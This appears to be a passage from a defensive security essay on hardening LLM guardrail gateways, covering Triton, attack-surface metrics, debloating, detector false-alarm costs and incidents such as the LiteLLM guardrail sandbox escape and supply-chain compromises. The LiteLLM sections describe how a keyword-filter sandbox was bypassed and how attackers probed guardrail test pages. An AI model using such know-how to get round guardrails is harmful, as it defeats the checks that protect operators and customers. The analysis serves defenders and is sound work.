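CISA's analysis confirms Schneider's position. Triton used a previously unknown flaw in versions 10.0 to 10.4 of the main processor's firmware (its built-in software). ICS-CERT lists two related flaws that government and Schneider investigators found while studying the malware. MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton* (2019), a catalogue entry last revised in April 2026, still gives this account.

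The early analysts didn't have all of the malware's files. Dragos hadn't received two of the components, and Midnight Blue didn't have the one that exploited the flaw. They were right that anyone on the safety network could load a program onto a controller whose key was turned to PROGRAM, which was the first half of the attack. The flaw then let that program take over the controller's firmware.

E&E News reports that the malware targeted version 10.3. Schneider had released version 10.5 in August 2009, and CISA found in tests that Triton, as written, didn't work on versions later than 10.4. An upgrade might therefore have stopped this malware, although CISA doesn't know whether the attackers could have adapted it.

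### A network card outside the key's control

The usual advice after Triton was to keep the key at RUN. Reid Wightman describes a weakness in that advice in Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)*. Triconex owners can add a card, the Tricon Communication Module, that connects the controller to an ordinary Ethernet network so that other systems can collect its data and engineers can program it from a workstation. Both functions are conveniences, and the safety program may keep running if the card fails.

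The card had two flaws, one that let an attacker disable it and another that let an attacker replace its software. Both could be exploited with the key at RUN, because the key restricts changes to the main processors but not to the card. An attacker could leave malware on the card, wait until an engineer turned the key for a legitimate change, and then load a malicious program. The card could also hide that program from the engineer's software. Keeping the key at RUN would then only delay the attack until the next maintenance visit.

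Dragos was describing a possible attack, and CISA knew of no public exploit for these flaws when it published its advisory in July 2020. Wightman expects other manufacturers' controllers with add-on network cards to have similar weaknesses. That is plausible, but confirming it would require testing each product.

Schneider had already fixed the flaws without documenting them. It released the last of the controller updates in February 2012, more than eight years before the advisory. Schneider told customers that new versions were available, but an owner deciding whether to interrupt a refinery to upgrade had no public record of the security reasons for doing so. Secrecy about the internals probably harmed the people it was supposed to protect here.

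The retailer could make a similar mistake by running a dashboard plug-in inside the gateway process. The deployment account would still own the rule files, but a flaw in the plug-in could let an attacker change verdicts in memory without touching those files.

### What applies to software guardrails

Many guardrails have a setting like PROGRAM. At the retailer, a developer might switch the refund check to record-only mode for a test and forget to switch it back. The gateway should return to blocking automatically after, say, two hours, and only a second person should be able to extend that limit. The alert should go to someone who can end the test. If staff see the same alert every morning for a harmless reason, they will learn to dismiss it, as the operators at Petro Rabigh did.

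Staff should also treat an unexplained guardrail failure as possible tampering. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs of the intrusion that preceded the August shutdown, judged 14 of them fairly easy to notice, and thinks the plant could have understood the attack in under ten days. Such signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, but the retailer can take a simple precaution. After a strange crash, an engineer can save the logs and a copy of the server's memory, then compare the running rules with the last signed package before putting the gateway back into service.

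Comparing files alone might miss an attack like Triton, which altered the controller's firmware in memory and disabled one of its integrity checks, so the retailer should also test the gateway from outside. A separate machine could request a forbidden refund on a dummy account every five minutes and raise an alert if the gateway approves it. Regular restarts also help, since CISA found that Triton's firmware changes wouldn't survive a full reset. Resets are easier for a retailer than for a refinery, because a retailer with two gateway servers can rebuild one each night from a signed package.

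When Petro Rabigh's security team began requiring login codes sent by text message during the recovery, the attackers changed the phone numbers on some accounts and collected the codes themselves. A write-path inventory could easily miss this route. The retailer's inventory should include the contact details that its login system relies on, because anyone who can edit an administrator's phone number may be able to log in as that administrator.

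### Where the comparison breaks down

Most software guardrails have no physical key. An administrator can change the retailer's rules remotely, and so can a thief with the administrator's login. The closest substitute is a hardware security token that a person must touch to approve each change. The touch shows that someone was present for that approval, but it doesn't lock the gateway, so anyone who controls the retailer's cloud account could still replace the whole server.

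A true physical lock would also be less practical for the retailer than for an industrial plant. Dragos describes safety systems as usually the most static part of a plant, so a key can stay at RUN for months and any attempt to load a program is suspicious. The retailer may change its refund rules several times a week, sometimes urgently. If each change required a trip to a data centre to open the lock, staff would soon leave it open.

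The retailer is also less likely than a refinery to discover an attack by accident. A refinery shutdown is obvious, but if a refund check stops blocking refunds, customers get their money faster and have no reason to complain.

Triton's developers had to fit their malware to one controller model and a narrow range of firmware, and they would have needed detailed knowledge of the plant they attacked to cause physical damage. Dragos therefore thought the attack would be very hard to repeat elsewhere. By contrast, thousands of companies may run the same version of a guardrail gateway, so an attacker who finds a way to reprogram one can try it on the rest the same day.

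A refinery also has protections that malware can't rewrite. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves, barriers around hazardous materials and safety circuits built from simple relays. The retailer can get similar protection by asking its payment provider to cap refunds at £2,000 a day and to raise the cap only after a phone call to a named director. An attacker who controlled the gateway completely could then steal at most £2,000 a day until someone noticed.

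## Estimating the security cost of a new feature

The retailer's administrators want a page on the gateway where they can test a refund rule before deploying it. The page would catch mistakes such as a limit of £500 typed instead of £50. Like the network card on the Triconex controllers, it would also give attackers another piece of software to send data to. The retailer should weigh the benefit against the risk before building the page, because people rarely agree to give up a feature once they rely on it.

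### Small mechanisms and hidden flaws

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 list of design principles begins with economy of mechanism, or keeping a design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any software, but they thought protection mechanisms needed it most because normal use doesn't reveal their security flaws. A shopper will complain if the gateway adds up an order wrongly, but nobody will notice a flaw that lets strangers edit the rules, because normal users don't try to. Someone has to find such flaws by reading the code line by line, which is only practical when there isn't much of it.

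Optional features also make testing harder. A gateway with ten settings that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible configurations, and an eleventh setting doubles that to 2,048. Most are probably harmless, but a tester can't tell in advance which ones.

The principle doesn't provide a way to estimate how much a particular feature would weaken security, though. An engineer who wants the rule-testing page can fairly reply that it is as small as it can be.

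### The attack surface metric

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, compared versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts. They rejected counting known flaws because that misses flaws nobody has found and treats trivial and disastrous ones alike. The same feature can increase exposure much more on one system than on another. By their count, switching on Microsoft's web server greatly increased the exposure of Windows NT 4.0 but barely changed that of Windows Server 2003.

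Howard's team used a list of 20 opportunities specific to Windows. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, replaced the list with three kinds of resource that any system has:

- Methods are the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send data out. The gateway function that reads a shopper's message is one.
- Channels are the connections an attacker can use to reach the system, such as a network port.
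- Untrusted data items are stored items that the system reads or writes and an attacker might also reach, such as database records, cookies and files. They include configuration files, which are write paths as well.

A simple count of these would be misleading, because code that runs as root, the account that controls a whole machine, is worth more to an attacker than code that can do very little. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each resource a damage potential-effort ratio:

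contribution = damage potential / effort

A method's damage potential depends on its privilege, since an attacker who takes over the method gains the same privilege. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type. Effort depends in every case on the access rights that the attacker must first obtain. The attack surface is then three sums, one for each kind of resource:

⟨ Σ damage(m)/effort(m), Σ damage(c)/effort(c), Σ damage(d)/effort(d) ⟩

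Here m runs over the methods, c over the channels and d over the data items. Manadhata and colleagues keep the three totals separate, and the person comparing two systems decides which matters most.

They tried this on two mail servers and two file-transfer servers, and published these results:

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (mail) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
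| Cyrus (mail) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (files) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (files) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Two of the methods totals contain arithmetic errors. The printed counts and scores give 473.67 for Courier and 322.00 for ProFTPD. The corrections don't change which server in either pair has the lower total.

The mail servers Courier and Cyrus are almost the same size, at about 33,000 and 34,000 lines of code. Courier scores worse on methods mainly because 56 of its entry and exit points run as root and are open to people who haven't logged in, while none of Cyrus's run as root. Cyrus has one more open network channel, so an administrator who worried mostly about open connections would still choose Courier.

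### How far to trust the totals

The scores are judgements, and different scores can reverse a result. Manadhata and colleagues gave root a damage potential of 5 and an ordinary logged-in user 3. When they widened the gaps between privilege levels enough, ProFTPD replaced Wu-FTPD as the more exposed server. Courier remained more exposed than Cyrus under almost every choice of scores, because it had many more entry and exit points. The researchers recommend medium gaps between privilege levels and medium or large gaps between access levels, so that neither dominates the result.

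They also asked 20 experienced system administrators whether the method made sense. Almost all (95%) agreed that methods are part of the attack surface, and the same share agreed about channels, while 85% agreed about data items. 70% agreed that the damage-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and 20% disagreed. Only 45% thought that a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicates the possible damage. Some of the doubters pointed out that the damage depends on the code that processes the data, which seems right. Manadhata and colleagues suggest that users could give every channel and data item a damage potential of 1, which would also help the retailer avoid disagreements about those values.

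Manadhata and colleagues also drew evidence from 110 Microsoft security bulletins published between January 2004 and February 2006, which yielded 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Microsoft tended to rate a flaw as more severe when the affected code had higher privilege, and as less severe when an attacker needed greater access rights. But Microsoft bases its ratings partly on impact and difficulty of exploitation, so the metric and the ratings may agree because they share the same reasoning. Comparing the totals with real attacks would be a better test, which the researchers left for later work.

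They do mention one real attack that fits, the Sasser worm, which spread through a flaw in a network interface that anyone could reach on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm didn't affect that version.

The metric measures a system's exposure, and the total doesn't indicate how many flaws the system has. A high total means that an attacker who finds a flaw can probably exploit it with less effort and do more damage. The metric also leaves out side channels, such as the timing differences that can show which of the gateway's checks refused a request.

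### Scoring the rule-testing page

The following scores are invented but use the same scale as the mail server scores. Suppose the gateway starts with a single checking method that runs under a restricted account (damage 3) and accepts requests from anyone with an ordinary login (effort 3). The method contributes 3/3, or 1. An administrator's login counts as effort 4.

| Design of the rule-testing page | Damage / effort | Methods total |
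|---|---|---|
| No page | None | 1.00 |
| Runs as root, administrators only | 5/4 = 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Runs as root, any ordinary login | 5/3 = 1.67 | 2.67 |
| Restricted account, administrators only | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Restricted account, any ordinary login | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2.00 |

The table is useful for ranking the designs, but a total of 2.25 doesn't mean that an attack has become 2.25 times as likely. LiteLLM's custom-code feature was close to the second row. Moving such a feature to a restricted account would reduce its contribution from 1.25 to 0.75 without removing anything administrators use.

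Some of these rankings don't depend on the exact scores. The restricted page for administrators will rank as safer than the root page for administrators on any scale that treats root as more dangerous. Comparing the root page for administrators with the restricted page for everyone is harder, because the first has more privilege and the second is easier to reach. With the scores above, the restricted page for everyone looks safer, at 2.00 against 2.25. If the retailer scored an administrator's login at 6 instead of 4, the root page would add only 0.83 and look safer. The retailer should try a few different scores and ignore any ranking that changes.

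The scale also needs adjusting for a company that handles money. Manadhata and colleagues scored only technical damage, though they note that their framework could include business losses. At the retailer, a method that issues refunds under a restricted account may be more dangerous than one that runs as root on a machine holding nothing valuable. The damage score should reflect which credentials a method can use and whether it can change the rules.

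The page may also add to the other two totals. If it needs its own network port, it adds a channel. If it saves test messages in a file that every account can read, it adds 1 to the data total, compared with 0.2 for a file that only root can read. Developers often forget such files because they think of the feature as only the page.

Another design adds nothing to the live gateway. Administrators could test rules on a separate copy that has dummy orders and no working credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly advised designers to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. The copy still contains the real rules, so it needs a login, but an attacker who took it over couldn't issue a refund.

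### Features that hardly anyone needs

The metric doesn't measure usefulness, so it doesn't show which features the retailer should drop. In *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017) measured both usefulness and security cost for the Firefox browser. They grouped 1,392 features that websites can use into 74 standards, each covering a function such as audio or 3D graphics.

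To estimate the benefit of a standard, two testers visited up to 40 websites that used it. They spent a minute on each site with the standard on and a minute with it off, and counted the site as broken if they could no longer do what they had done the first time. To estimate the security cost, the researchers counted past security flaws, published academic attacks, and lines of code that existed only to support that standard.

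Switching off more than 60% of the standards, one at a time, made no noticeable difference. Fewer than 1% of sites needed WebGL, the standard for 3D graphics, but it had accounted for 22 serious flaws since 2010. The standard that handles events such as button clicks had no serious flaws, and about 34% of sites needed it.

The researchers then blocked 15 standards together. This avoided 52.0% of the code paths tied to past flaws, and 94.7% of the measured sites kept working. Blocking 45 standards avoided 71.9% of those code paths, but the share of popular sites that broke rose from about 7% to 16%. The first 15 standards accounted for 89 past flaws, about six each, and the next 30 accounted for another 34, about one each. Most of the gain therefore came from blocking a few standards that were both risky and rarely needed.

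These results apply to casual browsing. The testers didn't log in to the sites, so they would have missed features that matter only to account holders. Also, a standard with many past flaws won't necessarily have many in future. When the researchers tried complex applications with the stricter settings, YouTube needed three of the blocked standards, so they allowed those three for YouTube and kept the rest blocked.

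The retailer can do the same with its gateway. An engineer lists the optional features, checks the logs for which ones each application has used in the past three months, and switches off the others. If an application needs a feature later, its team can request it. The engineer has to exempt rollback and the emergency stop on refunds, because staff hope never to use them and going by past use would mean removing them first.

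### Removing code nobody uses

Switching a feature off leaves its code in the software, so an attacker or a careless administrator may be able to switch it on again. Deleting the code, which researchers call debloating, looks more thorough.

Some encouraging results come from debloating web applications, which means removing code they don't use. *Less is More* (Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis, 2019) found that debloating removed code associated with tens of past vulnerabilities. *Minimalist* (Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues) made four web applications 18% smaller on average and removed 38% of their 45 known vulnerabilities, about twice as many as the amount of deleted code would predict.

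But automated tools often delete the wrong code. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) debloated 11 programs by hand and used the results to judge eight tools. Tools that decide what to keep by monitoring the program during tests removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. One of them deleted a safety check from a program that erases files, and the altered program erased a folder of essential system software when the tool tested it. Another left parts of the compression feature in a program that was only supposed to decompress. If a user asked that program to compress a file, it could delete the original without producing a compressed copy.

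Error handling is especially at risk of being removed by a debloating tool, because it runs only when something goes wrong, which seldom happens in ordinary tests. For example, the code that makes the retailer's gateway fail closed when a detector stops responding may never run during a test, so the tool could remove it as unused. The gateway would still pass every ordinary test but might let refunds through during an outage.

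More cautious tools, which analyse the code without running it, avoided most of these mistakes, but on average they kept 77% of the functions they should have removed.

Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* after testing ten tools on 20 programs. On programs of medium or high complexity, only 22% of attempts produced a passable result. Across all attempts, 13% produced a program that was both correct and robust. The tools typically didn't improve security significantly either.

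Brown and colleagues also question counting removed vulnerabilities as a benefit. A company that knows about a flaw can usually install a fix, which is cheaper and less risky than removing code. Deleting flawed code that an attacker can't reach may gain nothing. Unknown flaws are a better reason to remove code, but nobody can tell whether the removal eliminated any.

Another common measure is the number of gadgets, short fragments of a program's existing code that an attacker can chain together. *Is Less Really More?* (2019) disputes the assumption that fewer gadgets mean better security. According to Brown and colleagues, many tools introduce new gadgets while reducing the total, and an attacker may need only a few useful ones.

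A gentler approach is to block unneeded functions while a program runs. *RVDebloater* (2026) describes a system that does this for drones and other robotic vehicles, allowing different functions in each operating mode. It reduced the attack surface by an average of 41% when it chose the functions by analysing the code, and by 85% when it chose them by observing the vehicle in use. The larger reduction depends on having observed everything the vehicle might need to do. The system slowed the vehicles' software by 3.9%.

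The retailer probably shouldn't run an automated debloating tool on its gateway. It can get much of the benefit by leaving out optional packages when it installs the software, a choice the developers expect customers to make and have presumably tested.

### Code size as a guide to flaws

All this work assumes that more code means more flaws, which is only loosely true. *The Used, the Bloated, and the Vulnerable* (2021), a case study of an industrial application, cites empirical evidence that larger code bases are more likely to contain vulnerabilities. Snyder and colleagues found only a moderate relationship in Firefox. The standard that lets websites run background tasks had about 1,200 lines of its own code and 16 recorded flaws, while a standard for measuring page layout had about 2,200 lines and no recorded flaws.

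What the code does probably explains much of the difference. Programmers often make mistakes in code that runs at the same time as other code, as background tasks do. For the retailer, fifty lines that run an administrator's own program are more worrying than a thousand lines that draw charts of refunds. A line count is still useful for estimating how long a review will take.

A smaller program can also be less secure. Deleting the login check would shorten the gateway's code, and so would deleting the audit log.

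### When a feature is worth its risk

The attack surface metric has the same bias, because a login page, an audit log and an extra detector all add methods and files. A gateway that did nothing would get the best score, so the retailer also has to count the harm that a feature prevents.

A feature breaks even when

B = p × L

where B is the yearly cost of the incidents it prevents, p is the extra yearly chance that someone breaks in through it, and L is the loss if they do. If B is larger, the feature is worth adding, before counting the cost of building it.

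Suppose, with invented figures, that a payments company wants to let its fraud analysts write their own checks in code. The checks would prevent $40,000 of incidents a year. The code would run inside the gateway, where a break-in could cost $5 million, and the security team estimates that the feature would raise the chance of a break-in by one percentage point a year. The added expected loss is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000 a year, so the feature would leave the company $10,000 a year worse off.

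The 1% is the least reliable estimate here. At 0.5% the expected loss would be $25,000 and the feature would look worthwhile, while at 2% it would be $100,000. No company has enough experience of its own break-ins to tell these rates apart. The team can more easily work out the break-even chance, which is $40,000 divided by $5 million, or 0.8%. It can then discuss whether it expects fewer than one break-in through this feature every 125 years, though a confident yes would be surprising because the feature runs whatever code an analyst types.

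An average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. The company would gain a little in most years and lose $5 million in a bad one. If it couldn't survive that loss, it should reject the feature even if the feature would make money on average.

The company has more control over L than over p. It could run the analysts' code on a separate machine that receives an order's details, returns a verdict and holds no credentials. This follows the principle of least privilege, which *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, defines as working with "the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done". An attacker who broke into that machine could still approve false refunds, which might cost the company $200,000 before somebody noticed. Suppose one break-in in ten still reaches the gateway, and the machine costs $15,000 a year to run.

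| Yearly figures | Inside the gateway | On a separate machine |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents prevented | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss from a full break-in | 1% × $5 million = $50,000 | 0.1% × $5 million = $5,000 |
| Expected loss from a contained break-in | None | 0.9% × $200,000 = $1,800 |
| Cost of isolation | None | $15,000 |
| Net result | $10,000 loss | $18,200 gain |

Isolation turns the feature from a net loss into a net gain, provided that the isolation works. If half of all break-ins got past it, the expected losses would be $26,000, and the company would lose $1,000 a year after paying for the machine. The company should therefore have someone try to break out of the isolated machine before relying on the figures in the right-hand column.

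### The cost of false alarms

An extra detector may add very little to the attack surface, especially if it runs under a restricted account with no credentials. Its main cost is often the harmless requests that it blocks. If each of n detectors wrongly blocks a fraction f of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the fraction that at least one of them blocks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Five detectors that each block 1% of harmless requests together block 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of them. Each team can truthfully report that its own detector is 99% accurate on harmless messages, even though the system refuses nearly one shopper in twenty. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would have to block only about 0.2% of harmless requests.

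Real detectors aren't fully independent. The combined rate would stay at 1% if all five wrongly blocked exactly the same messages, and it would be 5% if no two ever made the same mistake. The retailer can measure the combined rate by running all five on a few thousand ordinary messages and counting how many are blocked by at least one detector.

Suppose the retailer receives 2,000 harmless messages a day. One detector wrongly blocks 20 of them, and five together block about 98. If every blocked shopper contacts support and each case takes five minutes, the four extra detectors create 6.5 hours of work a day. At £15 an hour, that costs nearly £36,000 a year, excluding lost sales from shoppers who give up and buy elsewhere.

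The fifth detector accounts for about 19 of those daily mistakes and £8,800 a year. To cover that cost, it would have to stop about 220 false £40 refunds a year that the first four missed. It blocks almost as many innocent shoppers as the first detector did, but has fewer attacks left to catch. Another general-purpose detector probably won't justify its cost, but one designed for a different kind of attack may.

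The retailer could instead block a message only when at least two of the five detectors flag it. If the detectors make mistakes independently, this would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%, but it would let through any attack that only one detector flags. It might be better to run each detector only where the kind of attack it detects can do harm. A question about opening hours doesn't need a refund-fraud check, and the retailer can send a refund request that triggers a single alarm to a person instead of refusing it.

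## What added features have cost real security tools

LiteLLM had already built the kind of page that the retailer's administrators want. Its gateway let an administrator write a guardrail as a short Python program and test it on sample messages before deploying it. For at least two months in early 2026, attackers could use the same feature to run their own programs on the server.

### Why customers wanted custom code

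Companies need some checks that no vendor sells. The retailer might want to block messages that mention an unreleased product, or hold a refund if the order came from a particular warehouse. LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* gives simpler examples, such as blocking US social security numbers and checking that a model's reply follows a required format. A custom check can also send the text to an outside moderation service and act on the result.

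Customers also want to test what they write. LiteLLM's *Guardrail Testing Playground* lets an administrator run several guardrails on the same text and compare the results.

To offer this feature, the server had to accept a program over the network and run it inside the gateway's own process, which held the model providers' keys and the database password. In LiteLLM's default Docker image, that process also ran as root. The main protection on the test page was a home-made sandbox that searched the submitted code for forbidden words. Like Geada's keyword patterns, it caught only the wordings its author had thought of.

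The German security company X41 D-Sec found a way around the filter on 13 February 2026. According to the company's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026), LiteLLM acknowledged the report five days later and expected to have a fix by the end of the following week. X41 D-Sec still had no fix on 8 April, when the agreed period of secrecy ended and it published its findings.

### What an attacker needed

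OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026) notes that, on its own, the flaw (CVE-2026-40217) required an administrator's credential in default configurations. It still gave an attacker more than the administrator's existing power to edit rules and switch off every guardrail, because someone who controls the server can copy the provider keys and use them elsewhere.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes two other flaws, one that gave ordinary users access to administrator-only functions and one that let them become administrators. The access an attacker needed therefore depended on the version of LiteLLM.

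| LiteLLM version | What an attacker needed to run code through a custom guardrail |
|---|---|
| 1.81.8 until 1.82.0 | An ordinary login and one privilege flaw, or no login if the owner had never set a master key |
| 1.82.0 to 1.83.9 | An administrator's credential, or an ordinary login and both privilege flaws |
| 1.83.10 to 1.83.13 | The known escape no longer worked, but ordinary users could still gain some extra permissions |
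| 1.83.14 onwards | LiteLLM had fixed all three flaws |

Early versions were worse because only the test page had even a word filter, and the functions that created and updated live guardrails did not, according to Obsidian Security. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) lists this as a separate flaw, fixed in version 1.82.0. Perhaps the developers expected untried code to arrive through the test page. Both routes ran the same kind of program with the same privileges, so both needed the same checks. Anderson requires a security mechanism to run on every attempt, and the retailer can test for this by submitting one forbidden rule through every route that accepts rules.

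Severity scores were a poor guide to this second flaw. GitLab lists a score of 4.7 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives 7.2 and mentions an original rating of 2.1 on a newer version of the scale. GitLab and Red Hat agree that the attacker needs high privileges, but GitLab rates the damage as low and Red Hat rates it as high. Red Hat's rating is more convincing, because code running in the gateway can read every secret the gateway holds. A company that installs fixes in order of score could easily have left this one for months.

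Many owners also left administrator access unprotected. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) surveyed 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key from the documentation or needed no login at all. Those servers had a very high damage potential-effort ratio, because an attacker could do the maximum damage on the scale with almost no effort. The percentage probably doesn't apply to gateways on private networks, whose owners have already taken some care. Some of the 295 may have been abandoned experiments, or decoys set up by other researchers.

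### What attackers tried

Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, ran such decoys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the test page between 15 April and 24 May 2026. Of these, 520 were identical requests that arrived on the first day, each carrying a harmless program that showed whether a guessed key worked and whether the server would run the code it received. The other 49 included the serious attempts, made in May, to collect stored credentials or run commands.

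Zenity Labs replayed two of the captured programs against a vulnerable gateway in its lab, and both worked. The decoys show that attackers were looking for the flaw within five days of its disclosure, but not how many real companies lost anything.

Companies that wanted to upgrade found conflicting advice. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting litellm package* (2026) gives 1.83.9 as the fixed version, Zenity Labs gives 1.83.10, and the text of OSV's advisory gives 1.83.11. But OSV's list of affected versions ends at 1.83.9, and another OSV entry recommends 1.83.11 while linking to 1.83.10 as the patched release. Obsidian Security's timeline supports 1.83.10. The developers merged the new sandbox on 15 April and released it in stable version 1.83.10 on 22 April. Version 1.83.14 followed three days later with the last of the privilege fixes, so it is the earliest version worth installing,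 though a current one is better.

Newer versions also fix flaws in other features. Shriki found that the gateway's connection to outside tools used a separate login check that accepted invalid credentials. That flaw is now in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

LiteLLM kept custom code but put tighter limits on it. A custom program can't import other code or open files, and by default the gateway stops it after 30 seconds. It can still make web requests, but the gateway blocks requests to internal addresses unless an administrator has listed them. One setting turns off that address check for the whole gateway.

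Even with a perfect sandbox, handing out LiteLLM administrator rights freely would be unsafe. Obsidian Security points out that an administrator can still start programs on the server through the feature that connects tools, which it calls a trade-off rather than a bug. A company should give those rights only to people it would trust with the server itself.

Custom guardrails have also caused harm without an attacker. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that logging the guardrails' results had exposed secret request headers in spending logs and traces. Headers are the part of a web request that often carries a password.

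### A script interpreter inside a malware scanner

Microsoft had made a similar choice in its malware scanner years earlier, for a better reason. Malicious scripts often hide what they do until they run, so a scanner that only reads their text will miss some of them. Microsoft therefore included an interpreter in the scanner's engine that could run suspicious JavaScript and observe its behaviour.

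In May 2017 Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, reported one in that interpreter (CVE-2017-0290). According to their report, *MsMpEng*, the interpreter ran without a sandbox under the most powerful account on the computer, and the scanner was on by default in recent versions of Windows. An attacker didn't need a login. The scanner examined files as they arrived, so an email could trigger the flaw before anyone opened it.

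This was more dangerous than LiteLLM's flaw in one respect, because Microsoft could not have required a credential. LiteLLM's feature was meant to run code from administrators, while the scanner existed to examine files from strangers. Microsoft could limit the damage only by writing the interpreter without mistakes or giving it less power.

Microsoft released a fix through the engine's automatic updates on 8 May 2017, within days of the report. It said in its advisory that it had no information that anyone had used the flaw against customers. In October 2018 Microsoft announced that the scanner could run in a sandbox, though at first most users had to switch this on themselves. Its engineers had to separate the parts that inspect files from the parts that need high privileges without slowing the computer too much, which is much harder to do in a finished product than in a new one.

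### A detection update that crashed Windows

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, which monitors company computers for attacks, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The outage was a failure of availability caused by a mismatch between a new feature and the data it received, not by an attack.

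CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the mismatch. In February 2024 the company added a template for describing attacks that misuse a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The template defined 21 fields, but the code that used it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every detection rule that used the template accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules sent out on 19 July did specify that field, and the software crashed when it tried to read past the end of the list. Because the software ran inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed as well.

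Testing missed the error because the earlier test rules had also left the last field open. A separate program that checked updates before release assumed the code would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing as they restarted and had to be repaired by hand. Cautious customers could choose to run an older version of the software, but this didn't protect them because new detection rules went to everyone at once. The company has since added checks on the number of fields. It now releases such rules in stages and gives customers some control over when they arrive.

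The same could happen at the retailer if it treats rule files as harmless data. Suppose a developer adds a "warehouse" field to the refund rules, but the gateway's code doesn't supply it. No existing rule uses the field, so the tests pass. Six months later someone writes the first rule that uses it, and the gateway stops responding. A test that fills in every field with a real value would find the fault as soon as the field was added.

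### Malware through the release channel

A security tool can also harm its users through its updates. In 2026 this happened with LiteLLM and with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software flaws. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the Trivy attack to late February, when attackers stole a privileged access token from the project's automated build system. Aqua discovered the theft and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the credentials it had missed to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool to malicious code. That tool ran the malware before the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected.

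LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check while building its releases. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three things that made this check dangerous: LiteLLM hadn't restricted Trivy to a specific version, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The founders believe the compromised scanner read those passwords. On 24 March, attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

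The compromised LiteLLM versions stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts their quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload. The longer period is the safer one to use when checking old installation records. The official Docker image was not affected because it specifies exact versions of its dependencies.

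LiteLLM then separated its build steps, began replacing its stored passwords with short-lived ones and signed its Docker images. Attackers still got through in October, and LiteLLM later said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. A customer who checked the signature would have learned only that the package came from LiteLLM.

The cause was another convenience, an experimental LiteLLM platform on which AI agents could propose code changes. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that the platform held a login token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token gave far more access than an agent needs to propose changes. On 27 May someone accidentally published the platform's master key. Staff noticed, removed the file and decided to revoke the key, but nobody did.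 On 10 October an attacker used the key to take the owner's token, then used the token to gain control of all the company's repositories.

Normally, an engineer had to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. The company had relaxed the rule that week to release fixes more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens by then and used one for each step. Staff at the Saudi refinery had similarly left their controllers' keys at PROGRAM. Wang cautions that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have left more obvious traces. That seems right, so the retailer's list of write paths should include every account that can switch off the approval rules.

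LiteLLM noticed the malicious version a little over an hour after its release, and PyPI froze it less than half an hour later. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times, Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

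### The cases compared

| Feature | Privilege | Untrusted input | Harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's custom-code guardrails | Root in the default image | Programs from anyone who had or could gain administrator rights | Possible theft of every credential on the gateway. Attackers tried this on decoys | Administrator checks, a new sandbox and fixes to the privilege flaws |
| Script interpreter in Microsoft's scanner | The most powerful Windows account | Any file that reached the computer | Possible takeover of the computer. Microsoft knew of no attacks when it published | A fix within days, and an optional sandbox the next year |
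| CrowdStrike's new detection template | Windows kernel | None from an attacker. The faulty rule came from CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million computers crashed | Checks on field counts, and release in stages |
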